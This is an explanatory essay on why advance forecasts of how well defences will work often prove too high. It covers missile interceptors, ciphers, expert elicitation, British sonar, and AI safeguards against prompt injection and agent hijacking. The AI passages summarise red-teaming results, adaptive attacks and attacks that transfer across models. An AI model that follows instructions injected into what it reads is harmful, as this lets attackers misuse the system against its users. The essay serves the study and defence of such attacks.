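# Overconfidence in advance forecasts of how well defensive technologies will work

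## What is being forecast, and what counts as overconfidence

Before a defensive technology goes into use, somebody has to judge how well it will work. An air-defence command must estimate what share of incoming missiles its interceptors will destroy before it can decide how many to buy. A standards body that adopts an encryption scheme must estimate how long the scheme will resist attack. A company about to release an AI model must estimate how well its safeguards will stop outsiders from misusing or manipulating the system. Engineers, expert panels and developers have made such estimates for decades. Some proved far too high when real attackers tested the technology, while others proved about right or too low. People in weapons testing, cryptography, computer security and the psychology of judgment all face the question of whether these errors lean in one direction and why they might, but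 they use the word "overconfidence" for several different things.

An efficacy forecast is an estimate, made before field use, of how often a defence will succeed. It can come from a calculation, tests, or expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or ranges from specialists. For an AI system, the forecast may form part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The field outcome is what the defence later achieves against real attackers or in real conditions. Overconfidence is a mismatch between forecast and outcome, so establishing it requires both numbers.

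### Numbers that resemble forecasts

A design target states what a defence ought to achieve. The model in Wilkening's *A simple model for calculating ballistic missile defense effectiveness* (2000) starts from such a target, a chosen probability that no warhead leaks through, and works back to the performance that the equipment would need. That performance consists of the chance that the sensors detect, track and correctly classify a warhead, and the chance that a single interceptor then destroys it. If a planner sets the target at 80% and the finished system falls short, a forecast has failed only if somebody also predicted that the system would reach 80%. A target in a programme document is easy to mistake for a prediction because it reads much like one.

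People make sales claims to win a buyer, a budget or a vote, and often quote a success rate that counts only a convenient set of cases. In testimony of June 2002, General Kadish of the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency showed a slide on how often test interceptors had succeeded in the "endgame", the last phase before impact. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group, objected that the statistics were inaccurate, that they lumped different types of defence together, and that an endgame rate was irrelevant. For example, if in ten tests four interceptors fail before they get near the target and five of the other six hit, the endgame rate is 83%, but the defence has stopped only half of the warheads. A seller who exaggerates on purpose is not overconfident, though a sales claim may also be a sincere forecast.

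Claims that officials make after a battle describe what has already happened, so they are not forecasts. The long dispute over how many missiles the Patriot system intercepted in the 1991 Gulf War is relevant to forecasting only because nobody can score a forecast without reliable data on the outcome.

A test result records how a defence did against the attacks in the test. It becomes an efficacy forecast when someone projects it onto future attackers. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested published defences for language models against stronger attacks than the inventors had used. It presents its figures as the results of a harder test and says explicitly that they do not correct the original papers. An inventor who reported that 2% of attacks got through was right about the attacks tested. The inventor, or a reader, was overconfident if they expected only 2% of everyone else's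 attacks to get through too.

### Overestimation, overprecision and calibration

Suppose forecasters expect each of twenty defences to stop 95% of attacks, but the defences stop 60% on average. This is overestimation, which means forecasting a higher success rate than the one later observed. The gap is 35 percentage points, though a defender may care more that 40 in 100 attacks got through instead of the forecast 5, eight times as many. One or two of the defences may well have stopped more than 95%, because forecasts can be too high on average even when some are too low.

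If the forecasters also give a range for each figure, say 90% to 98%, and say they are 90% sure that the outcome will fall inside it, about eighteen of the twenty outcomes should fall within their ranges. If only five do, the forecasters have shown overprecision, which means that their ranges were too narrow to contain the outcome as often as they claimed. Forecasts can be overprecise without overestimating. For example, forecasts of 60% with a range of 55% to 65% would show no overestimation if the outcomes averaged 60%, but they would show a great deal of overprecision if those outcomes were scattered between 30% and 90%.

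In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) distinguished overestimation from overprecision, which psychologists had long treated as one. They also separated out overplacement, mistakenly believing oneself better than others. Overplacement matters less for defences because a product can outrank all its rivals and still fail most of the time. In the studies of overprecision they reviewed, when people gave ranges they were 90% sure of, the ranges contained the right answer less than half of the time.

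Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* gives the example of a general who puts his chance of winning a battle at 70% and loses. He may have judged badly or been unlucky, and one battle cannot show which. Testing such forecasts requires many battles with 70% forecasts, of which generals should have won about 70% if they were well calibrated. Friedman applied this test to survey answers from nearly 2,000 national security officials, and statements to which they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time. Most of the statements concerned current facts in world affairs, so the figure illustrates poor calibration but does not measure skill at predicting how well defences will work.

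A forecast about a rate seems easier to check than the general's, since a single defence may face hundreds of attacks. If a defence stops each attack with probability 0.95, and the attacks are independent, it should stop about 95 out of 100, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.95 × 0.05), or roughly 2. A result of 60 would then be too low to be explained by bad luck.

The weak point in this arithmetic is the assumption that layers and attempts fail independently. A common-cause failure is one fault or countermeasure that defeats several layers or attempts at once. When such a failure decides the outcome, a hundred shots provide little more information than one. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* describes a likely instance in the American system against long-range missiles, in which an interceptor reportedly failed a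 test because of a battery problem apparently common to all interceptors of both types then in service. The problem had not appeared in earlier tests and emerged under more stressful conditions.

This makes it harder to judge an individual forecaster. Suppose someone gives a defence a 95% chance of working every time and a 5% chance of containing a flaw that defeats it completely. That person also expects it to stop 95% of attacks on average, but a total collapse would not prove them wrong. Across twenty such defences, they would expect one collapse. If the defences do not share their flaws, the chance of eight or more collapses, which would bring the average down to 60% or lower, is about three in a million, so that result would show that the forecaster was overconfident. Evidence of overconfidence therefore has to come mostly from sets of different defences, and a long record for one defence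 is no substitute.

### What "success" is a share of

Forecasts for interceptors are usually stated per shot or per warhead. Engineers speak of a kill probability, the probability that the system will intercept and destroy a warhead. But the people being defended may care about the whole attack. If a defence stops each of ten warheads with probability 0.95, independently, the chance that none gets through is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A critic who compared the 95% forecast for each warhead with the 60% success rate for whole attacks would wrongly judge the forecast overconfident.

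A cipher has no comparable rate. Almost every attempt to break a sound one fails, but once somebody finds a practical attack, the cipher fails for everyone who relies on it. Computer security calls this a class break, a vulnerability that breaks an entire class of systems and not only one (Schneier 2016, *Class Breaks*). Cars, by contrast, break down occasionally and at irregular intervals, and repair shops can keep up, Schneier told the security outlet SecureWorld. The useful forecast for a cipher is therefore a probability attached to a period, such as a 95% chance that no practical attack appears within twenty years. Some schemes have been broken long before their designers expected, but a single break cannot show that a 95% forecast was unreasonable, for the same reason that the general's one defeat cannot.

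AI safeguards fall somewhere between these cases. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of attack goals that an attacker reaches at least once. These two figures can differ widely. The 2026 system card (a developer's published account of a model's testing) for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 gives both for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides an instruction in an email, web page or file so that an AI agent will follow it. An automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. With the model's extended reasoning switched on, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Adding a filter on the material that the agent reads reduced these figures to 0.18% and 4 of 40.

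The second number can't be calculated from the first. If every attempt had the same independent 0.56% chance of success, the attacker would have broken about 27 scenarios, since 1 − 0.9944²⁰⁰ is roughly 0.67. The real count was less than half of that, so the successes must have been concentrated in the weaker scenarios. A forecast for an AI safeguard is therefore close to meaningless if it leaves out the number of attempts. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) does include it, stating that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half of the time when they had ten attempts.

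Persistent attackers also succeed more often because language models can respond differently to the same input. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried five malicious tasks on an agent built on a model from October 2024. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) reports that the average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when the testers repeated each attack 25 times.

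AI safeguards can also suffer something like a class break. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against each model, and certain families of attack often worked on more than one model, possibly because the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions.

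The right unit for a forecast depends on the harm. A company that wants to keep nuisance messages away from its customers can use the share of attempts that get through. If one success would let an attacker delete a firm's records or obtain instructions for a weapon, the forecast should give the chance that a patient attacker ever succeeds.

### Static tests and adaptive attacks

A static test tries a defence against a fixed set of attacks that the testers chose without regard to that defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or adjusts the method to defeat that particular defence. Real attackers can adapt in this way at least some of the time, and a forecast based only on static tests doesn't account for this.

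In CAISI's work on agent hijacking, the strongest attack from an existing public test set succeeded 11% of the time against the 2024 model. Staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, using some of the tasks in a simulated workplace. On the remaining tasks, which they had held back, the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The gap between static and adaptive attacks can be smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful attack of each kind against each of several defences. On one small model, the average success rate rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On another model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

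The gap often arises because a defence removes the sign that known attacks look for but leaves the weakness itself in place. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) gives an example from data privacy, where an attacker tries to work out whether particular data was used in training. The attacker's score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. Deleting certain telltale tokens (the text fragments that a language model works with) cut a naive attacker's score to 0.548, so the defence appeared to work. An attacker who knew about the deletion and measured something else still scored 0.694.

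An adaptive test can overestimate or underestimate how well a defence will work in the field. Anthropic points out that its attackers could practise on the scenarios used for scoring and had many tries at each, whereas a real attacker usually does not know the target's set-up and risks detection with every attempt. That would make the published rates too pessimistic. But the attacker in its coding test had trained against earlier models before being used on Claude Opus 5, and one trained against the new model might have done better.

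### Selected, secret and disputed cases

Failed defences become better known than those that quietly succeed, which can make even perfectly calibrated forecasts look badly overconfident. Suppose forecasters gave each of 100 defences a 90% chance of holding, and 90 held. Historians then write about all ten failures and only five of the successes. Their readers see 15 cases in which the defence held five times, and conclude that defences given a 90% chance of holding do so about 33% of the time.

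Collins makes a related complaint in *Overconfidence* that, in stories where overconfidence brings someone down, hardly anyone assessed the overconfidence before the fall. The storyteller infers it from the failure, which makes the explanation circular. The same problem affects any reference class, a set of similar past cases whose outcomes serve as the starting estimate for a new one. A class assembled from well-known disasters will give far too gloomy an estimate. A sounder class starts from a list fixed before the outcomes were known, such as all the ciphers entered in a public competition.

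Selection can also make defences look more effective than they are. Developers may drop their weakest defences before anyone outside sees them, and a defence that nobody has seriously attacked can appear to work.

Secrecy and disputes make it even harder to correct for any of this. Friedman notes that in national security, important events are rare, practitioners seldom put explicit probabilities on their judgments, and the judgments that matter most are often classified. Outcomes can be secret too. An intelligence service that has broken a cipher has a strong reason to hide it, so in the public record that cipher looks the same as one that is still secure. Where the outcome is public, the parties may disagree about what counts as a success, as they did with Patriot. For AI safeguards, there is often no agreed measure of success. The same key update of the *International AI Safety Report*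 calls their overall effectiveness uncertain and attributes this to a shortage of shared metrics and methods for evaluating their real-world performance over time.

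## How engineers and expert panels estimate a success rate

A new defence has no track record, so forecasters have to estimate its success rate from other evidence. Engineers multiply the success rates of individual steps, calculate the effect of repeated shots or extra layers, and use trial data where they can. When they have too little data, they ask specialists. Each method produces a percentage that looks definite but depends on an assumption that is hard to check before a real attack.

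### Multiplying the steps in a chain

To destroy a warhead, a missile defence has to detect it, track it precisely enough to aim at, identify it as a warhead, pass the tracking data to an interceptor, and hit. In a chain calculation, an engineer estimates the chance that each step succeeds and multiplies the results. If each of these five steps works 95% of the time, the whole sequence works about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). To reach 95% overall, each step would have to work about 99% of the time.

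Wilkening's model is a chain of this sort. He combines detection, tracking, classification and the reliability of the shared command system into a single probability, P(track), because a failure in any of them affects every shot at the target. He then multiplies P(track) by the chance that the interceptors destroy a properly tracked target. When he wrote, designers apparently expected a single interceptor to destroy such a target 80% to 85% of the time. He thought someone optimistic about new sensors could put P(track) above 0.95, and perhaps above 0.99, for simple attacks. Multiplying these figures gives each interceptor a roughly 76% to 84% chance of success. Wilkening warned that countermeasures could lower both probabilities by an amount that was difficult to estimate.

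Multiplying the success rates of the steps is exact if each rate is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier steps have succeeded under the same conditions. But an engineer may only have rates from separate tests under different conditions. With decoys, for example, the defence has to decide how closely an object must resemble a warhead before it fires. A loose standard means fewer real warheads are mistaken for decoys, but more interceptors are wasted on decoys. In one of Wilkening's examples, ten warheads arrive with two convincing decoys each, so the defence faces 30 apparent warheads, and 100 interceptors are only as effective as 33 would be without decoys. An engineer who combined the identification rate from a loose standard with the interceptor supply from a strict one would forecast a performance that no single standard could achieve.

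Treating the steps as independent can make a chain forecast too low. If the same bad conditions tend to spoil several steps at once, the failures overlap, so fewer attempts fail in total. For five steps that each work 95% of the time, multiplying the rates gives a forecast of 77%, but if the steps always fail together, the true rate is 95%. An incomplete list of steps is more likely to cause overestimation. If all the steps are independent and an engineer overlooks a sixth that works 80% of the time, the forecast is still 77% but the true rate is 62%.

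General Kadish's 88% endgame success rate covers only the last step of the chain. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, he blamed many of the test failures on quality-control problems that arose earlier.

### Firing several interceptors at one warhead

A defender can make up for a mediocre interceptor by firing several. If n interceptors each hit with probability p, and they fail independently, they all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one hits is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, four interceptors that each hit 56% of the time will all miss about 4% of the time (0.44⁴), which gives a success rate of about 96%.

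Engineers apply the same reasoning to layers of different defences by multiplying the layers' leakage rates. Wilkening gives the example of two layers that each stop 97% of warheads. Together they would stop about 99.9%, giving a probability of about 0.9 that none of 100 warheads would get through. He adds that there are few ways to test, under realistic wartime conditions, whether the layers fail independently.

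The calculation depends on the interceptors failing independently. Suppose instead that a common cause defeats all four in 20% of attacks, and that in the other 80% each interceptor independently has a 70% chance of success. The single-shot success rate is still 56% (0.8 × 0.7), but the chance of at least one hit falls to 79% (0.8 × (1 − 0.3⁴)). The share of warheads that get through rises from about 4% to about 21%.

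The later interceptors add much less than the formula implies. The first one succeeds 56% of the time. If it misses, the common cause is more likely to be present, so the second succeeds only 38% of the time. After two misses the third succeeds 19% of the time, and after three misses the fourth succeeds 7% of the time. Wilkening gives a more general formula that remains correct when failures are linked, 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − kₙ). Each k is the chance that a shot succeeds given that all the earlier ones missed, so it is a mistake to use 56% for every k.

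In this example, no number of interceptors could raise the success rate above 80%. Mostly Missile Defense's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) describes a similar limit for any defence whose interceptors might all fail for the same reason. Even a small shared failure rate matters if the goal is strict. Wilkening calculated what a defence would need to have a 0.8 probability of stopping all ten warheads in an attack. If P(track) was below 0.978, no number of interceptors could meet that goal, however accurate they were.

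The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight* (2016) says failures could be linked if a component fails in every interceptor, enemy countermeasures confuse the whole defence, or one interceptor affects another's chances. Wilkening mentions a radar that cannot track and communicate with many interceptors at once. Testing interceptors one at a time would not reveal how strong such links are, because a lone interceptor succeeds 56% of the time whether or not its failures are linked to those of others. To find out, engineers would have to fire salvos at test targets or identify the shared weakness by studying the design.

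### The 97% claim for US homeland missile defence

In October 2017, President Trump told Fox News that the United States had missiles that could "knock out a missile in the air 97 percent of the time". He added that sending two of them would knock down the incoming missile (Grego, 2017, *No, Missile Defense Will Not Work 97% of the Time*). The only system able to defend the American homeland against long-range missiles was Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), which fires interceptors from Alaska and California at warheads in space.

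The 97% figure probably comes from the layering formula. Panda and Narang (2017), in *Deadly Overconfidence*, reconstructed it from a plan to fire four interceptors at each incoming missile. With a single-shot rate of about 57%, the formula gives 1 − 0.43⁴, or 96.6%. Negin (2017), in *Hyping US Missile Defense Capabilities Could Have Grave Consequences*, repeated a *Washington Post* derivation that starts from 60% and gets 97.4%. Panda and Narang suspected that the president had heard the figure for four interceptors in a briefing and applied it to one. If so, the two interceptors he mentioned would have stopped the missile about 82% of the time.

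These are reconstructions by outsiders, but earlier official testimony supports them. General Patrick O'Reilly, then director of the Missile Defense Agency, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in December 2010 that GMD's chance of intercepting a missile from Iran was "well over in the high nineties", which he attributed to the number of interceptors available. He also reasoned that if the system had 30 interceptors and fired four at each missile, an enemy would have to launch more than seven missiles at once to overcome it. He gave no probability that all four interceptors would fail together.

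The single-shot rates came from a short test record. Panda and Narang counted ten successes in 18 tests, or 56%, while Grego counted nine. She also noted that only four of the ten tests since the system's nominal deployment in 2004 had succeeded. Assuming each interceptor had a 40% to 50% chance of success, she calculated that a single warhead would get past four interceptors 6% to 13% of the time. If an enemy sent five missiles, the chance that at least one got through would be 28% to 50%. Grego called this a best case because it assumed, among other things, that the interceptors shared no design flaw, but they had suffered from guidance problems that took nearly a decade to diagnose and fix.

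For a larger attack, Panda and Narang considered 11 missiles, enough to use up all 44 interceptors then planned. If each missile independently has a 96% chance of being stopped, the chance of stopping all 11 is 66%. In the common-cause example, if the cause affects the entire attack, the defence stops all 11 missiles 73% of the time, which is better than with independent failures. But in 20% of attacks the common cause lets all 11 through, so on average 2.3 missiles get through instead of 0.4. A forecast that gives only the chance of a perfect defence leaves out this difference.

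GMD had never faced a real attack when the president spoke, so there was no field outcome to compare with his 97%, but critics could show that it didn't follow from the tests. Edward Aldridge, a senior Pentagon official, gave a better example of an advance forecast. In March 2003, before GMD was in service, he told senators that its effectiveness was "in the 90 percent success range", according to Negin. The later record of four successes in ten tests suggests that this was far too high for a single interceptor. For a salvo of four, the same record gives 87% if interceptors fail independently, which is close to his figure. Anyone scoring his forecast would have to settle which he meant and whether the interceptors would really fail independently.

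### Carrying trial results over to the field

Using a trial result as a forecast assumes that real attacks will resemble the trial in every respect that affects the outcome. This is doubtful when the testers fix many of the conditions in advance. Negin reports Grego's analysis of a May 2017 GMD test that the Missile Defense Agency declared a success. The operators knew roughly when and where the target would take off, what path it would follow and how it would look to their sensors. They fired one interceptor at one target, which flew more slowly than a missile able to reach the continental United States and carried no realistic decoys. Some other GMD tests included decoys, but Grego wrote that the designers had made all of them easy to tell apart from the warhead.

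Vice Admiral James Syring, then the agency's director, said the May test was "exactly the scenario we would expect to occur during an operational engagement". The Pentagon's testing office had been more cautious in 2016, when, according to Panda and Narang, it could not quantify the system's performance and credited it with only a limited capability to defend the homeland. Negin reports that after the May test the office raised its assessment to a demonstrated capability against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures.

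Engineers who are still developing a system have good reason to script its trials, because they can learn more from a failure if they have kept most of the conditions constant. A success in a scripted trial shows that the equipment can work, but it is much weaker evidence of how often it would work against an enemy who chooses the time, the route and the decoys.

Even if the conditions were realistic, 18 tests would leave a wide margin of error. Ten successes in 18 independent tests give a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 75% for the true success rate. Putting those limits into the formula for four interceptors gives a range from 81% to more than 99%. The Union of Concerned Scientists says it takes dozens of tests to know the system's reliability with confidence. Estimating a rate near 56% to within ten percentage points either way would take about 95 tests.

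The tests also have to be of the same system. GMD changed over the period, and Panda and Narang thought that the newer kill vehicle, the part of the interceptor that strikes the warhead, probably had a higher assumed success rate than its predecessor. A rate averaged over both could be wrong for each of them. Engineers also learn nothing about later steps from a test that fails early. In one GMD test, vibrations from the kill vehicle's thrusters disrupted its guidance system. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that a test in January 2010 would presumably have had the same problem if it had got that far.

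### Asking experts and weighting their answers

Many defences have no usable trials, so analysts turn to expert elicitation. They usually ask each expert for a middle estimate, which the true value is equally likely to fall above or below, and a range. The range commonly runs from a value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below to one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. The analyst then combines the answers, which may disagree widely. A simple average gives equal weight to every expert, including those whose ranges nearly always miss the true value.

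Cooke's classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke described in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), sets the weights by testing the experts. Along with the questions of interest, the experts answer questions from the same field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Each expert's three values divide the possible answers to a question into four zones. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall into those zones, in order.

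The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would, by chance, miss these proportions by at least as much as this expert did. For N questions, observed shares sᵢ and expected shares pᵢ, the analyst calculates 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ). The score is the chance that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom would be at least this large. The model penalises overprecision very heavily. If an expert answers 20 questions and four true answers fall outside the 90% ranges, two on each side, with the rest split evenly above and below the middle values, the score is about 0.62. With 12 outside, split the same way, it is about 0.000001.

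Calibration alone would reward experts who give enormous ranges, so the model also includes an informativeness score, which is higher when an expert concentrates probability in a narrow part of the range that the whole panel considers possible. The analyst weights each expert by the product of the two scores, and usually gives no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff. Informativeness scores tend to differ by a factor of a few, while the calibration scores in the example differ by a factor of several hundred thousand, so an expert can't make up for poor calibration by being precise.

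The method works only if experts who do well on the test questions also do well on the real ones. This is more plausible when the two sets of questions are closely related. An expert might know a great deal about past attacks and still judge a new defence poorly. Weighting also can't correct an error that the whole panel shares, which is the expert-panel equivalent of a common-cause failure.

### What security specialists expected of attackers

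Computer security researchers have used this approach because companies rarely publish details of the attacks they suffer. *Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks* (Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt, 2012) is based on specialists' answers about 24 scenarios in which someone exploits a software flaw to run their own code on another person's machine. Sixteen scenarios involved attacks on servers, and eight involved attacks on the machines that connect to them. Sommestad and colleagues used Cooke's model to combine the answers because, they explained, no quantitative data existed on how difficult such attacks were or how well security measures worked against them.

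A related study, *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks* (Holm, Sommestad and colleagues, 2012), compared expert estimates with actual attacks. Fifteen participants completed a survey before a cyber-defence exercise in which a 16-person team attacked networks run by six teams of defenders. They estimated the probability that an attack would succeed in eight scenarios, which varied by whether the attacker had a legitimate user's access to the service, how severe the software flaw was, and whether the machine had non-executable memory, which stops it from running code placed in areas meant for data. The table shows the average estimate for each scenario, with the standard deviation in brackets.

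| Attacker's access and severity of the flaw | With memory protection | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Access, high severity | 85.6% (8.3) | 81.2% (14.5) |
| Access, medium severity | 74.6% (11.5) | 65.7% (14.3) |
| No access, high severity | 54.7% (25.4) | 52.3% (30.2) |
| No access, medium severity | 42.9% (21.7) | 43.7% (28.5) |

The panel saw almost no value in the memory protection. In three of the four comparisons, their average estimate of the attacker's success was slightly higher with the protection than without it. Holm and colleagues found that the overall difference was not statistically significant, and suggested that attackers could easily adapt their methods to get around the protection. The experts disagreed roughly twice as much when the attacker had no access as when the attacker had it, but their average confidence in their own answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, stayed between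 3.1 and 3.6 in every scenario.

The exercise produced results for one scenario, with high-severity flaws and no memory protection. A model fitted to the experts' answers predicted that 80.5% of attacks would succeed if the attacker had access. The attackers made 169 attempts on seven types of system and succeeded 56 times, or 33.1%. Individual experts had estimated between 50% and 99%, so even the lowest estimate was too high. They had underestimated the defence, which is the opposite of the error people usually worry about.

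This result calls for caution, partly because some experts might have taken "an attack" to mean repeated attempts with different settings, as Holm and colleagues acknowledged. By that definition, the attackers' success rate was 100%, since they broke into every type of system at least once, and the experts had underestimated them. The attackers also lacked legitimate access to some of the services, which made the real task harder than the scenario. This probably explains only part of the gap, because the fitted model still predicts a success rate of about 52% for attackers without access. Success rates ranged from 5.6% for one type of system to 77.8% for another, so factors beyond the three in the survey clearly mattered a great deal.

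Holm and colleagues recommended giving more weight to better experts, for example with Cooke's model. They couldn't apply the model themselves because they had asked for single percentages and had no set of test questions. But weighting couldn't have brought the panel's estimate for this scenario below 50%, because a weighted average can't be lower than the lowest estimate in it.

A more precise question might have helped more, especially one that specified the attacker's skill. *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts* (Holm and Sommestad, 2017) describes a later experiment with 1,223 attempts to break into machines using ready-made attack scripts, chosen with an automated scanner and not adapted to their targets. Eight attempts succeeded, about 0.7%, and all eight used the same script. The targets differed from those in the exercise, so the two rates are not directly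 comparable, but Holm and Sommestad concluded that attacks on servers were still too complicated for novices who could not adjust their tools.

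## Wartime and test-range records of weapons defences

Holm and colleagues could check their panel's estimate because the exercise produced a count of attempts and successes. Wars rarely allow such a check, because officials tend to express their confidence beforehand in words rather than percentages, and crews in combat have more urgent tasks than keeping records for analysts. British sonar allows the fullest comparison, because ministers and admirals described their hopes for it in the 1930s and detailed figures exist for the shipping lost after war broke out. The argument over the Patriot missile is almost entirely about how well it performed. American officials have made forecasts for their defence against long-range missiles, but it has never faced a real attack.

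### What the British navy expected from sonar

German submarines, or U-boats, came close to defeating Britain in the First World War. Ships hunted submerged U-boats by listening for their noise, which gave a rough direction but no distance. The British then developed ASDIC, now usually called sonar, which sends pulses of sound through the water. The echo from a submarine's hull gives both its direction and its distance.

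Confidence in the device grew well before the Second World War. In 1935 Samuel Hoare, the foreign secretary, told the cabinet that the Admiralty, the department that ran the navy, was less worried about submarines than it had been in the First World War. Lord Stanley, a junior minister, told Parliament in 1936 that the navy had an "almost fool-proof" anti-submarine device. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Neither Navy Was Ready* (1981), the Naval Staff claimed in 1937 that submarines would now face a defence that largely took away their invisibility.

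Geoffrey Shakespeare presented the navy's budget to Parliament on 16 March 1939. In *Mr. Shakespeare's Statement* (1939), published in Hansard, the official record of debates, he describes joining submarine hunts and imposing his own tests in case the scientists were taking advantage of a layman. He said the hunters had found the exact position of the submerged submarine in nine cases out of ten. Shakespeare understood that Winston Churchill had had a similar experience, and Churchill told the House that he agreed.

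The nine-in-ten figure came from a test of an unstated number of hunts, and it measured only how often the hunters located the submarine. To protect a convoy of merchant ships, a warship also has to be close enough to get an echo, keep track of the submarine, and drop its explosives near enough to do damage. If those other steps together worked half the time, a 90% location rate would mean that 45% of hunts succeeded.

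Shakespeare actually forecast only that the submarine menace would be less serious in any future emergency than it had been in the First World War. He based this partly on ASDIC and partly on the record of convoys. From the summer of 1917 to the end of the war, submarines sank 102 of the 16,500 ships that sailed in convoy on the Atlantic route, or 0.6%. He also told Parliament that the Admiralty did not think ASDIC infallible, that ASDIC would fail under certain conditions, especially with inexperienced crews, and that the navy still needed many more anti-submarine vessels.

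This confidence rested on narrow trials. The U.S. Naval Institute found that the navy had tested its anti-submarine tactics only in daytime, in good weather, in limited areas and for short periods. Almost all the exercises dealt with protecting the battle fleet, although slow merchant convoys would need protection too. British planners also assumed that submarines would attack while submerged. The trials therefore bore little resemblance to a U-boat attack on the surface at night.

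The navy's only chance to try ASDIC against a real opponent before 1939 came during the Spanish Civil War, when Italian submarines twice attacked British destroyers. The destroyers failed to sink any of them. The historian Joseph Maiolo, whose research is summarised in Airminded's *Light and sound*, found that the navy's political head, Duff Cooper, lied to Parliament about one of these failures by claiming that no submarine had been there. Two encounters are too few to estimate a success rate, but they were the only evidence from outside exercises and should have made people less sure of ASDIC.

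Cooper's lie fits a wider policy that Maiolo describes. The Admiralty managed public information about ASDIC to make foreign powers doubt the value of submarines and build fewer of them, and to calm fears at home. Lord Stanley's claim was therefore at least partly meant to persuade, and Shakespeare's may have been too. Hoare made his remark privately to colleagues, so it is better evidence of what the Admiralty believed, but it can't be scored because it contains no number.

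The German navy largely shared the British view. One of its 1939 studies assumed that Britain's detection equipment was good enough to make torpedo attacks on a protected convoy impossible. The U.S. Naval Institute lists this belief among the reasons Germany gave submarines a minor role, and counts only 26 ocean-going U-boats at the start of the war. An exaggerated forecast of a defence can therefore improve the outcome it predicts, because attackers who believe the forecast attack less.

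### The first ten months at sea

*Submarines in World War I*, a history that continues into 1940, has figures for comparing the early part of World War II with World War I. The table gives approximate averages. The 1918 figure for monthly tonnage sunk per U-boat is the tonnage each one sank divided by its average life at sea.

| | 1915–16 | Last year of the First World War | September 1939 to June 1940 |
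|---|---|---|---|
| U-boats at sea at any time | 15 | 40 | 6 |
| Tons of shipping sunk by U-boats per month | 200,000 | 300,000 | 106,000 |
| Tons sunk per U-boat per month at sea | 13,000 | 7,500 | 18,000 |
| Average life of a U-boat at sea | 10 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Tons sunk for each U-boat lost | 130,000 | 45,000 | 53,000 |

Shakespeare's forecast looks right if judged by total losses, which were about a third of those in the last year of the previous war. But Germany had far fewer U-boats at sea. Each sank more than twice as much tonnage per month as a U-boat had in 1918 and survived only half as long, so Germany sank slightly more tonnage for each U-boat it lost than it had in 1918.

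This is a poor result for a device that was supposed to have ended the danger, but the comparison is unfair in some ways. Britain began the war with only about 220 vessels equipped with ASDIC, whereas the Allies had more than 3,000 anti-submarine ships in 1918. U-boats were also faster by then, could dive deeper, and carried torpedoes that left no visible wake. Surface ships on their own sank 15 of the 21 German U-boats known to have been lost to Allied action in those ten months, whereas they had accounted for only about 45% of the U-boats sunk in the First World War.

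About 2,500 ships sailed in convoy each month, and U-boats sank about five of them, or 0.2%. The loss rate for ships sailing alone was about four times as high. ASDIC was partly responsible for the convoys' low losses, because U-boat crews had reason to fear the escorts. But many convoys had few escorts or none, and a convoy can also avoid attack because no U-boat finds it.

The record does not show how often real hunts located their submarines, so nobody can compare the wartime rate with Shakespeare's nine in ten. It does show that escorts were using a great deal of effort and many depth charges on wrecks, whales and other things that returned an echo, a problem his figure left out. Scientists were soon working on ways to help operators tell these echoes from those of submarines. A crew that attacked every echo would find nearly all of the submarines but soon run out of depth charges, and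 decoys create a similar problem in missile defence.

By the summer of 1940 Germany was losing U-boats faster than it could sustain, and it changed tactics. Karl Dönitz, the commander of its submarine force, had argued before the war that submarines should attack on the surface at night, and he had rehearsed joint attacks by several U-boats. In a passage that the Naval Submarine League discusses, Dönitz cites the British naval historian Stephen Roskill as evidence that these joint attacks caught the British largely unaware during the first year and a half of the war. This was an adaptive attack, as the term is used for AI safeguards, because the U-boats stopped doing what the defence was good at detecting.

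### The specialists' forecast and the planners' forecast

The usual explanation, established by Roskill in the official history of the war at sea, is that overconfidence in ASDIC led the Royal Navy to believe it had mastered the submarine, so it neglected anti-submarine tactics and did not expect surfaced attacks at night. Franklin (2001), in *British anti submarine tactics 1926-1940*, examined official and private papers from the period and disagreed with much of this.

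The Royal Navy's anti-submarine specialists made a fairly careful forecast of what ASDIC could do. They didn't think it could clear even a small area of water of submarines, but they thought a ship within about ten miles of an accurately reported submarine would have a fair chance of hunting it successfully. Franklin's study of the first nine months of the Second World War supports them. When a U-boat revealed itself near ships with ASDIC, by attacking or being seen, those ships had a good chance of destroying or damaging it.

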